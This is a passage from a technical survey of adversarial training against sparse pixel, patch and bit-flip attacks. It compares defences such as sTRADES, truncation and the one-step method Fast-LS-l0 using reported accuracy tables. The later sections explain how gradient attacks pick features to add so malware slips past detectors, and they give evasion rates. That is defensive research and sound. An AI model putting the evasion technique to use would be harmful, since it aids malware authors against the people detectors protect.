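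| | **10** | 61.7% |
| | 20 | 60.0% |

Choosing the gradient at random adds about 20 points over either version alone and needs no extra computation, because each batch still needs only one attack. Running both versions on every batch would double the attack's computation. A model trained against only one version can probably adapt to the kinds of changes that version finds, much as the PGD0-trained model did. The result of switching every five epochs fits this explanation, since the model then has five passes through the data to adapt to one version and forget the other.

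The training budget has the largest effect on robust accuracy. With a test budget of 20 pixels, training at 20 pixels gives 34.0%, and training at 120 pixels gives 61.7%. A likely reason is that 20 steps are too few to find the most damaging 20 pixels. An attack that can change 120 pixels probably includes some of the damaging ones even in 20 steps, so the model trains on changes about as harmful as those a longer attack would find with a smaller budget. Robust accuracy falls again above 120 pixels. At 200 pixels the attack can replace almost a fifth of the image, and the model may then use much of its capacity on images that no attacker limited to 20 pixels could produce.

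Frequent restarts use up steps that a short attack needs to refine its choice. Waiting for 3 unchanged steps instead of 10 during training lowers robustness by 10 points, although the same change barely affects a 10,000-step evaluation. Restarts may not be necessary in training. Waiting for 20 steps effectively rules them out in a 20-step attack and lowers robustness by only 1.7 points. A difference that small could be due to chance, and Zhong and Liu compared the settings on the same measure they report as their main result, which slightly favours the best-scoring setting.

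sPGD also stops working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. This saves computation, especially early in training, when most images break quickly. It also means that the model trains on images just past the point of failure, which may have a lower loss than the worst allowed change. The min-max objective asks for the highest loss, so this is a departure from it. The ablations do not separate its effect from the rest of the method.

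### sAT and sTRADES

Zhong and Liu used the adapted attack with two training losses. sAT uses the standard loss on attacked images. sTRADES uses TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 to balance clean and robust accuracy. For an image x, its label y and its attacked version x′, the TRADES loss is

loss(x, y) + λ · difference(output on x, output on x′).

The first term of the TRADES loss rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the model if its class probabilities change under attack, and the weight λ balances the two. In sTRADES, the attack still raises the ordinary loss against the correct label, and training uses the TRADES loss only to update the model's weights.

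Zhong and Liu trained an 18-layer network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained a 34-layer network, using only sAT, for 40 epochs on ImageNet-100 and 20 epochs on a German collection of traffic signs. The training budget for these larger images was 1,200 pixels, six times the test budget on ImageNet-100 and twice that on traffic signs.

| Dataset and test budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (sAA) | Attack success rate |
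|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k = 20 | Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| | PGD0 | 77.5% | 2.4% | 96.9% |
| | PGD0 with TRADES | 90.0% | 4.5% | 95.0% |
| | sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 57.2% |
| | sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100, k = 10 | Ordinary | 74.3% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| | PGD0 with TRADES | 70.7% | 10.2% | 85.6% |
| | sAT | 67.0% | 41.6% | 37.9% |
| | sTRADES | 70.9% | 50.2% | 29.2% |
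| ImageNet-100, k = 200 | Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| | PGD0 | 76.0% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
| | sAT | 86.2% | 61.2% | 29.0% |
| Traffic signs, k = 600 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| | PGD0 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| | sAT | 99.8% | 85.4% | 14.4% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it does on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-100, however, the sAT model is 3.2 points more accurate on clean images than the undefended one. Random-looking changes to scattered pixels may work as data augmentation there, though a sample of 500 test images leaves several points of uncertainty. The traffic-sign results may make all the models look better than they are. Zhong and Liu took their test images from the dataset's original training set, which contains series of about 30 frames of the same physical sign, so some test images could be near-copies of training images.

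Zhong and Liu report that 10,000 steps of sPGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 42 to 45 minutes on one V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Training attacks 50,000 images in each of 100 epochs with up to 20 steps per image, or up to ten times as many steps in total. The attacks alone would therefore take roughly seven hours, or less if many succeed early. ImageNet-100 needs a similar number of steps, but training takes far longer because the images have 49 times as many pixels and the network is deeper.

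### Why sTRADES does better than sAT

sTRADES beats sAT on clean and robust accuracy at once, although its loss exists to trade one against the other. The gain in clean accuracy is the easier one to explain. sAT trains only on attacked images, in which the attack may have replaced up to 120 of the 1,024 pixels, while sTRADES also trains on the clean ones. TRADES raised the clean accuracy of PGD0 training too, from 77.5% to 90.0%.

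Softer targets probably explain much of the gain in robustness. Suppose the model gives a clean photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog. After the attack, sAT pushes the model towards 100% cat, even if the changed pixels have destroyed some of the evidence. sTRADES trains it only to keep the 70–30 split. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that, in training with one-step attacks, soft labels did more than the trade-off loss to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a model resists the weak training attack but not stronger ones. Soft labels may matter less in training with a 20-step attack, because that attack is stronger.

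The TRADES loss improves robustness little unless training uses a good attack. Adding TRADES to PGD0 training raised robust accuracy at k = 20 by only 2.1 points and lowered it at k = 10 from 15.1% to 13.9%. Adding TRADES to sPGD training raised accuracy at k = 20 by 25.5 points.

Part of that gap may come from unlucky training runs, because Zhong and Liu describe sAT as relatively unstable. They appear to have trained separate models for test budgets of 10, 15 and 20 pixels, since the clean accuracies differ. They were 86.4%, 80.9% and 84.5% for sAT, and within half a point of 90% for all three sTRADES models. The sAT model for 15 pixels looks like a poor run, because its robust accuracy of 37.6% is barely above the 36.2% that the sAT model for 20 pixels reached at its larger budget. The sTRADES model for 15 pixels reached 63.7%. Because each budget has its own model, the results do not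 form a success-rate curve.

Most of the gap remains under a newer attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested both CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 images with sAA and with its own attack, a random search that uses gradients to suggest changes. When an image counted as broken if either attack succeeded, robust accuracy was 31.9% for sAT and 56.3% for sTRADES, compared with 35.2% and 61.3% under sAA alone. The combined figures are more reliable. sPGD alone would greatly overstate the models' robustness, because training has made the gradients it uses misleading in both.

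### Training against patches

sAT and sTRADES are much weaker against compact patches. To protect models against these, Zhong and Liu changed sPGD to keep a score for each possible patch position instead of each pixel. The attack selects the positions with the highest scores and adds a block of pixels to the mask for each one. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, apart from smaller step sizes and a longer wait before restarts when the attack is used as a test.

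| Test attack | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on patches of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 patches | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 patch | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 patches | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100, one 14 × 14 patch | 14.6% | 39.6% |

In the table, training on the same perturbation shape as the attack raises robust accuracy by 25 to 29 points. It lowers clean accuracy by at most two points on CIFAR-10 and by about five on ImageNet-100. A developer who expects stickers should therefore train on patches rather than rely on a model trained against scattered pixels.

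Training with a larger budget than the test budget also helps here. A developer can enlarge the budget by adding patches or by making each patch bigger. Zhong and Liu compared these two options at a similar number of changed pixels. Against two 3 × 3 patches, robust accuracy was 72.3% after training with more patches of the original size and 67.9% after training with larger patches.

### Building truncation into the network

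Another defence changes the network so that a few extreme inputs have less influence. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, call this truncation. A neuron in the first layer normally multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. With truncation, it leaves the k largest and k smallest products out of the sum.

For example, suppose the products are 0.4, −0.3, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and a positive sum means "cat". The ordinary sum is 1.0. With k = 1, truncation drops 0.5 and −0.3, which leaves 0.8. If an attacker changes one input so that the product 0.5 becomes −100, the ordinary sum falls to −99.5 and the answer is no longer "cat". The truncated neuron drops −100 and 0.4, which leaves 0.1, so its answer is still "cat". No change to a single input can push this truncated sum below 0.1.

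Truncation has some theoretical support. Beliaev and colleagues studied two classes whose inputs have bell-shaped distributions over d independent coordinates. They wrote the attacker's budget as d to the power α and asked how large α can be before the error exceeds a chosen level. As d grows, the best truncated linear classifier tolerates nearly the same α as the best classifier of any kind. The result ignores factors that grow more slowly than any power of d, so the actual budgets can still differ considerably. Finding the truncated classifier's best weights requires minimising its error under attack, which is why truncation is combined with adversarial training. For two-class problems with any data distribution, *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) bounds how much worse such a classifier can do on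 new data than on its training data.

Beliaev and colleagues attacked the training images with Sparse-RS, using k = 10 and 300 queries per image, and added the successful attacks to the clean training data. They repeated this every few epochs rather than every batch, which makes a slow attack practical. They let the attacker set values up to 100 times outside the normal range because they wanted a defence against changes of any size. The table gives robust accuracy at k = 8 for a small MNIST network and for VGG-19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR images.

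| Network, all with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no truncation | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, truncation | 98.7% | 85.9% | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR, no truncation | 87.7% | 52.9% | 40.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR, truncation | 87.3% | 70.7% | 61.3% | 53.1% |

Truncation doubles robust accuracy on CIFAR at 5,000 queries and barely lowers clean accuracy. It adds little computation, roughly that of one more layer. But the robust accuracy of both truncated networks was still falling when the tests ended, so a longer attack would probably succeed on more images.

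The wide range of values also exaggerates the benefit of truncation for real images. Beliaev and colleagues measured how many pixels another black-box attack had to change on the median MNIST image. With values up to 100 times the normal range, the attack had to change 1 pixel without truncation and 17 with it. Within the normal range, it had to change 13 without truncation and 21 with it. The second comparison is the relevant one for an attacker who edits image files, because a real pixel cannot be brighter than white.

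In a later journal version, Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues (2024) made truncation work with any type of network. They multiply each input by a learned weight, set the k largest and k smallest products to zero, and leave the others in place. The output has the same layout as the image, so a convolutional network can process it.

Truncation could also be combined with sPGD training, but the attack would have to account for zero gradients. When a neuron drops an input's product, that input has no effect on the neuron's output, so its gradient there is zero. In the journal version, which truncates once before the whole network, a dropped pixel value has zero gradient for the entire model. sPGD would then have no gradient to follow for that pixel, even if a different value would not be dropped and would change the prediction.

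## Cutting the cost with one-step training

The attack accounts for most of the computation in sparse adversarial training. For each batch, 20 steps of sPGD take up to 20 forward and backward passes through the network, while the weight update takes one. A one-step attack would cut the total from up to 21 passes to 2. In dense adversarial training, using one step reduces robustness only slightly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) lists a one-step method for CIFAR-100 with a robust accuracy of 26.6%, compared with 26.9% for a multi-step method that takes three times as long to train.

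Sparse training loses far more robustness when cut to one step. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, NeurIPS 2025) reports that cutting sPGD from 20 steps to one on CIFAR-10 with k = 20 lowered robust accuracy under sAA from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. The paper, which is the final version of the preprint *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, also presents a one-step method that avoids most of this loss.

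### How catastrophic overfitting looks in sparse training

The collapse of one-step sAT is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which the model resists its training attack but not stronger ones. In dense training it happens suddenly. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under multi-step attacks dropping to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply.

Sparse training has no such clear threshold. Zhong and colleagues trained models with one-step sPGD at budgets of 20, 40 and 120 pixels, and all three overfitted. The training logs showed two signs of this. Accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on clean ones, although an attack should make images harder to classify. Clean accuracy also swung widely throughout training, even near the end, when the low learning rate should let the weights settle.

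The first sign probably appears because the attack uses the correct label to decide what to change, so the changes can reveal the label. A model that learns to use this clue does well on attacked images without learning to ignore damaging pixels. Clean images don't contain the clue, and a stronger attack makes different changes.

### Wrong positions rather than wrong sizes

In dense training, the overfitted model has usually adapted to perturbations of one size. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that smaller perturbations fool such a model more often than larger ones. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same pattern as a distorted decision boundary, where the model withstands the full perturbation but fails somewhere between it and the clean image.

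Zhong and colleagues checked whether sparse training fails in the same way. They took the change δ that one-step sPGD makes to 20 pixels of an image x, and tested the models on x + α·δ for α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.2, each changed pixel moves a fifth of the way to its new value. The table shows the percentage of images each one-step sAT model classified correctly.

| Training budget | α = 0 (clean) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (full attack) | sAA, k = 20 |
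|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5 | 69.1 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| 40 pixels | 70.2 | 64.3 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| 120 pixels | 32.5 | 24.5 | 41.5 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

Shrinking the change to a fifth of its size lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 points, so sparse training has a mild form of the problem seen with dense perturbations. The size of the changes cannot explain the collapse, though, because sAA fools the models on every image while changing the same number of pixels. But the experiment does not prove that the pixel positions are wrong, since it shrinks all changes together and doesn't try new colours at the same pixels.

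Zhong and colleagues therefore also compared the positions of the changed pixels directly, using models trained with 20-step sAT. If two attacks each change k different pixels, the resulting images differ in 2k pixels. The images from one-step sPGD and sAA differed in about 1.75k to 2k, so the two attacks had few pixels in common. Two random choices of 120 pixels out of 1,024 would share about 14. The images would then differ in about 1.77k pixels if both attacks gave the shared pixels the same colours, and 1.88k if not. The one-step attack may therefore match the stronger attack's choice of pixels little better than chance.

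*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a reason why one gradient is a poor guide to which pixels to perturb. Late in an attack, it ranked the unchanged pixels by how much harm the gradient predicted from changing them, and compared this with the harm each change actually did. The rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.28 on nine models trained against dense or similar attacks, but −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES. On the sparse-trained models, the pixels with higher predicted harm therefore tend to do less harm. A 20-step attack can partly recover from a bad choice by updating its scores, but a one-step attack cannot, because it computes only one gradient.

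### Why remedies from dense training fall short

Many remedies for dense training adjust the size of the perturbation. One popular remedy starts the one-step attack from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that as the step size grows, overfitting begins with the images that have the largest gradients, so its method adapts the step size to each image. Neither remedy would move a sparse attack to more harmful pixels.

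Zhong and colleagues tuned eight existing remedies for sparse training on CIFAR-10. Five had robust accuracy of 0.0% or 0.1% at k = 20, and two reached 8.9% and 14.1%. Only NuAT did well, at 51.9%. NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, much as TRADES does, so it does not depend on getting the size of the perturbation right.

Another remedy comes from training under a limit on the sum of all changes. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that such models overfit because the usual one-step attack puts its whole budget into a few positions. Their method spreads the perturbation out more. That can't be done here, because a sparse attacker can change only a few pixels by definition.

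Training with a larger budget helps the attack include the pixels that sAA would pick, partly by chance, since 120 random pixels would include about 12% of them and 20 would include about 2%. In one-step training, however, raising the budget from 20 to 120 pixels lowers clean accuracy from 77.5% to 32.5%. Dense training has a similar problem. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* found that two basic one-step methods gained nothing from a larger training budget because they overfitted.

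### Why small weight updates can have large effects

Zhong and colleagues attribute the unstable training to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent works best when the gradient changes gradually as the weights change. Their argument that sparse training violates this condition goes as follows:

1. Take two nearly identical sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, such as those before and after one update. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the most harmful allowed changes to the same image under each set.
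2. The developer computes the training gradient on x + δ₁ for the first set of weights and on x + δ₂ for the second. The two gradients can therefore differ because the weights differ or because the attacked images differ.
3. If the model's outputs and their gradients change at limited rates, the difference between the two training gradients is at most A·|θ₁ − θ₂| + B·|δ₁ − δ₂| + C, where A, B and C depend on the model.
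4. As the two sets of weights get closer, the first term shrinks to zero, but the second may not. If two groups of pixels are almost equally harmful, a tiny update can change which group is worse, and the attack then jumps from one to the other.

A dense attack can also switch abruptly, but each value moves by at most 2ε. In a sparse attack, a switch can change every selected value by the full range from 0 to 1. The next table gives the largest possible distance between δ₁ and δ₂ at common CIFAR-10 training budgets, both as the sum of absolute differences and as the straight-line distance.

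| Limit on the attacker | Largest sum of differences | Largest straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 120 pixels (360 colour values) | 720 | 26.8 |
| Dense, ε = 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 |
| Sum of all changes at most 24 | 48 | 6.9 |
| Straight-line length at most 0.5 | 55 | 1.0 |

Zhong and colleagues give sums of 24 and 1 for the last two rows, which are too low. Two changes that each add up to 24 can differ by a total of 48, and two changes of length 0.5 can differ by a total of 55 if they spread over all 3,072 values. Even with the corrected sums, the sparse distance is by far the largest.

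The bound allows for large jumps but doesn't show that they happen. It is also loose, because C stays the same even when δ₁ and δ₂ are identical and the true gradients nearly agree. To measure the actual roughness, Zhong and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. These eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in its most curved directions. They grew with the training budget, and even at k = 1 they were larger than under any of the other three limits. Moving the weights slightly along the two most curved directions raised the k = 1 model's loss to around 60, while the dense model's loss stayed near 1.

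They also measured the average distance between the training gradients produced by a one-step and a multi-step attack, which was 15.8 for sparse attacks at k = 1 and 0.00067 for dense attacks. A one-step attack is therefore a good substitute for a longer one in dense training, but in sparse training it can move the weights in a quite different direction.

The distance between perturbations can't be the whole explanation, though. At k = 1, the largest straight-line distance is only 2.4, compared with 3.5 for dense perturbations, yet the measured loss was much rougher. The comparison also doesn't separate cause from effect, because only the sparse models in it had overfitted catastrophically, and that overfitting may itself have made their loss rough.

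A test with 20-step sAT gives better evidence that roughness contributes to the failure. Zhong and colleagues removed sPGD's rule of stopping once the model misclassifies a training image. With a budget of 40 pixels, the attack was at least as strong as before, but the gradients became very large and the model overfitted catastrophically. At 120 pixels, training diverged. Early stopping therefore saves time and also helps prevent sparse training from collapsing, which can happen even with a 20-step attack.

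### How Fast-LS-l0 smooths the loss

Fast-LS-l0, the one-step method that Zhong and colleagues propose, leaves the one-step attack in place and changes the training around it. The "LS" stands for loss smoothing. On CIFAR-10, each batch goes through these steps:

1. Add noise by changing up to 240 random pixels in each image.
2. Attack the noisy image with one step of sPGD and a budget of 120 pixels.
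3. In the second half of training, update the image's soft label, a list of class probabilities that starts as the correct label. The new soft label is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the model's current output.
4. Compute the TRADES loss, using the noisy image as the clean one and the soft label as the correct label, and update the weights.

If the model's output for an image labelled "cat" is 70% cat and 30% dog, the soft label after one update is 97% cat and 3% dog. After a second update with the same output, it is about 94% cat and 6% dog. The method also gives less weight to ambiguous images, those whose soft label doesn't clearly favour one class.

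In theory, soft labels lower the bound on how fast the loss can change with the weights, but they don't affect the bound on jumps in its gradient. Mixing the clean loss into the attacked loss lowers the second bound. With the mixture that Zhong and colleagues tested, 25% clean and 75% attacked, the term for the distance between perturbations shrinks by a quarter.

In the experiments, soft labels matter more than this theory would suggest. The table gives robust accuracy under sAA at k = 20 for one-step training on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are versions of sTRADES that use different training attacks. The attack in the ordinary version raises the loss against the label, while the attack in the other version increases the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images.

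| Additions | sAT | 25–75 mixture | sTRADES, label attack | sTRADES, output attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Soft labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Soft labels and noise | 43.8% | 39.2% | **63.0%** | 62.6% |

Soft labels alone raise sAT's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, while the mixture alone raises it to only 2.6%. The soft labels have to follow the model's predictions, since ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label by the same fixed amount, leaves robust accuracy at 0.0%. Noise barely changes the robust accuracy of plain sAT but adds 14.5 points when combined with soft labels.

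Without additions such as soft labels and noise, the output attack beats the label attack by 24.4 points. This fits the idea that models overfit by using the attack's changes to predict the label, since the output attack never uses the correct label directly. Zhong and colleagues instead attribute the gain to better adversarial examples. With soft labels and noise, the two attacks perform about equally well, and the label attack takes less computation. Fast-LS-l0 uses the label attack by default.

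Smoothing also makes the training budget matter much less. Fast-LS-l0 reached 61.4% when trained at 20 pixels, 62.1% at 40 and 63.0% at 120, whereas 20-step sTRADES gained almost 28 points when its training budget rose from 20 to 120 pixels. sTRADES therefore probably needs the larger budget only partly because a short attack fails to find the worst 20 pixels.

Fast-LS-l0 also works on other types of network. On ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, it reached 78.6% robust accuracy, while one-step sAT collapsed to 0.8%. On Swin-T, a transformer, Fast-LS-l0 reached 58.9% and one-step sAT collapsed to 0.1%. Adding the same techniques to a one-step method for dense attacks raised its robust accuracy only from 39.4% to 42.4%, because that method was not collapsing.

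### Comparison with multi-step training

Soft labels and noise also help 20-step training, so the fairest comparison uses them in both methods. In the table below, "sTRADES+" is 20-step sTRADES with soft labels and noise.

| Dataset and test budget | Training | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (sAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k = 20 | sTRADES | 5.5 h | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| | sTRADES+ | 5.4 h | 82.2% | 65.5% |
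| | Fast-LS-l0 | 0.8 h | 82.5% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet-100, k = 200 | sTRADES | 359 h | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| | sTRADES+ | 360 h | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| | Fast-LS-l0 | 44 h | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100, k = 10 | sTRADES | 5.2 h | 70.9% | 50.2% |
| | sTRADES+ | 5.7 h | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| | Fast-LS-l0 | 1.1 h | 65.3% | 52.2% |
| Traffic signs at 32 × 32, k = 12 | sTRADES | 1.1 h | 97.8% | 67.4% |
| | sTRADES+ | 1.1 h | 95.6% | 75.2% |
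| | Fast-LS-l0 | 0.1 h | 97.8% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10, Fast-LS-l0 reaches 63.0% in about 50 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation graphics card, while sTRADES+ reaches 65.5% in over five hours. The 2.5-point gap is larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.7 points for both methods. On ImageNet-100, the one-step method takes 316 fewer hours but scores 5.4 points lower.

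The gap is widest on traffic signs, at 12 points. The best model there, 20-step sAT with soft labels and noise, reached 77.6%. Fast-LS-l0 may also be weaker on this dataset than its score suggests. No single attack in the test pushed its accuracy below 74%, but together they reduced it to 63.2%, so each attack failed on many images where another succeeded, and a more thorough search would probably succeed on more.

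A stronger attack could also change the ranking. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* lowered the score of 20-step sTRADES by 3.3 points, but the paper did not test it on Fast-LS-l0. The 1.3-point lead of Fast-LS-l0 over plain sTRADES on CIFAR-10 is too small to rely on until someone runs that attack on both.

### What to monitor and when to use more steps

A developer who trains with one-step attacks should log accuracy on clean images and on attacked training images after every epoch. If accuracy is higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones, or clean accuracy jumps up and down late in training, the model is probably overfitting to the attack. The size of the training gradient is also worth logging, since it grew sharply when 20-step sAT collapsed.

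A model may not be robust even when the training log shows no warning signs, so the developer should also run a stronger attack on a few hundred held-out images every few epochs. Sparse-RS suits this purpose because it doesn't use gradients. These checks should continue until training ends. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a model trained on CIFAR-100 with a one-step method against dense attacks collapsed late in training, after the epoch at which it had done best on the validation images. Saving the model at each check lets the developer return to a version from before a collapse.

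Multi-step training is still worthwhile when the dataset is small. On the traffic signs, 20-step training took about an hour and made the model much more robust. It is also better when clean accuracy matters, because plain 20-step sTRADES classifies 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, 7.3 points more than Fast-LS-l0, with nearly the same robust accuracy. One-step training is most useful for large images and for comparing many settings. In the second case, a developer can use it to narrow down the settings and then train the final model with 20 steps.

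## Training against bit flips in binary inputs and stored weights

If every input value is 0 or 1, a sparse attacker only has to choose which values to flip. Many malware detectors use such inputs. An attacker who can tamper with the computer's memory may instead flip bits in a trained model's stored weights. Budgets for the two kinds of flip are not comparable, because a changed weight affects every prediction rather than the prediction for one input.

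### How a gradient ranks the flips

Suppose a detector gives each of six features a weight, adds up the weights of the features an app has, and labels the app malware if the total is above zero. If features 1 and 5 have weights 1.2 and −0.3, an app with only those two features scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The gradient of the score is the list of weights. Flipping a 0 to a 1 adds the feature's weight and flipping a 1 to a 0 subtracts it, so flipping a feature with value x and gradient g changes the score by (1 − 2x)·g.

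| Feature | Value | Gradient | Change in score if flipped | Possible by adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.2 | −1.2 | No |
| 2 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.3 | No |
| 6 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |

Removing feature 1 would lower the score most, but it might break the malware. Adding feature 2 is the next best flip and brings the score to −0.1, so a budget of k = 1 is enough. The ranking is exact here because the detector is linear. In a neural network it is approximate, so attacks usually recompute the gradient after some flips or check how flips change the loss.

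Attacks designed for images treat the values as continuous and round them at the end, which can miss the best flip. For example, Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the change with the smallest Euclidean length. Here that change raises features 2, 3 and 4 to 0.45, 0.36 and 0.27, which brings the score to zero. Rounding at 0.5 then sets all three back to 0, and the attack fails. Random rounding, in which a value of 0.45 has a 45% chance of becoming 1, succeeds about half the time.

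Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured how much success an attack loses this way. They proposed a rule that sets features to their new values one at a time, starting with the largest continuous change, and stops once the detector labels the app harmless. In the example, it would add feature 2 and stop. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled an undefended Android detector on every malicious app with this rule, but on only 49.5% with the better of the two ordinary rounding methods.

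### Training on programs with added features

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, trained detectors on Windows programs described by 22,761 binary features, one for each Windows function a program might use. Their attacks could add features but not remove any that the program already had. They attacked only the malicious programs in each batch, since authors of harmless software have no reason to avoid detection. They compared four attack rules, each with 50 steps:

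- Fixed rounding moves every value by 0.02 per step in the direction of the gradient's sign, then rounds at a fixed threshold.
- Random rounding takes the same steps but draws a new threshold for each feature.
- The "many at once" rule flips every feature whose predicted effect on the loss is at least the root mean square of the gradient's entries.
- The "one at a time" rule flips the feature with the largest predicted effect.

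Only the last rule sets a small limit on the number of changes, at most 50 added features. With the rounding rules, any feature whose gradient stays positive rises from 0 to 1 over the 50 steps, so one attack could add thousands of features.

The table gives evasion rates, the percentage of all malicious test programs that each detector missed. The last column gives the rates for an attack by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the "harmless" output instead of the loss.

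| Training | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many at once | One at a time | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Many at once | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One at a time | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
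| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Every detector resists the attack it was trained against, but only the one trained with random rounding also resists most of the others well. Its highest evasion rate, 35.0%, includes the 5.7% of malware that it misses without an attack, so the attack succeeds on about 31% of the malware it would otherwise detect.

Training with one change at a time protects against the same attack but almost no others. One reason may be that the rounding attacks can add far more than 50 features. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not report how many features the attacks added, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the budget and how much from the choice of features.

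The variety of the training examples probably matters too. Al-Dujaili and colleagues estimated how many distinct malicious feature vectors each detector was trained on. Random rounding produced about four times as many as ordinary training, while the "one at a time" rule produced no more than ordinary training. The protection also raised the share of harmless programs labelled malware from 8.2% to 11.8%.

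### Evasion at several feature budgets

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later tested the random-rounding method on Android apps with a stronger attack and counted the changed features. Their attack, σ-binary, uses gradients to search for the smallest number of flips and applies their rounding rule during the search. They ran it on 3,104 malicious apps, each described by 10,000 features. The attack altered the feature lists, not the apps themselves, so some changes might be hard to make in a working app.

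| Detector | Evasion, k = 10 | Evasion, k = 50 | Evasion, no limit | Median changes needed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.1% |
| Trained with random rounding | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 | 6.5% |
| Trained with a mixture of attacks | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 | 10.4% |

Random rounding nearly halves evasion at 10 changes but helps little at 50. Training with a mixture of attacks does better than PAD-SMA at 10 and 50 changes, but slightly worse when there is no limit. PAD-SMA combines an adversarially trained classifier with a second network that flags altered inputs. In earlier tests without a limit on changes, 15 gradient-based attacks each evaded it less than 17% of the time.

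The three defended detectors raise two to three times as many false alarms as the undefended one. Some of their apparent robustness could come from labeling more apps as malware, which makes a detector harder to evade even if it has learned nothing about attacks.

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning entry in a 2025 malware-detection competition that allowed false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps. The team trained on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. There were about 1.46 million possible features. The training attack goes over each batch several times, keeping a set of at most k feature changes. Each pass updates the network's weights, then flips the eligible features with the largest gradients. If the set grows beyond k, the attack drops some changes at random.

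DeepTrust combines two networks trained this way, each with different settings. An app can pass as harmless only if it lowers both networks' scores. The table gives attack success rates calculated from the published detection rates.

| Detector | Malware detected without attack | False alarms | Success, k = 25 | Success, k = 50 | Success, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
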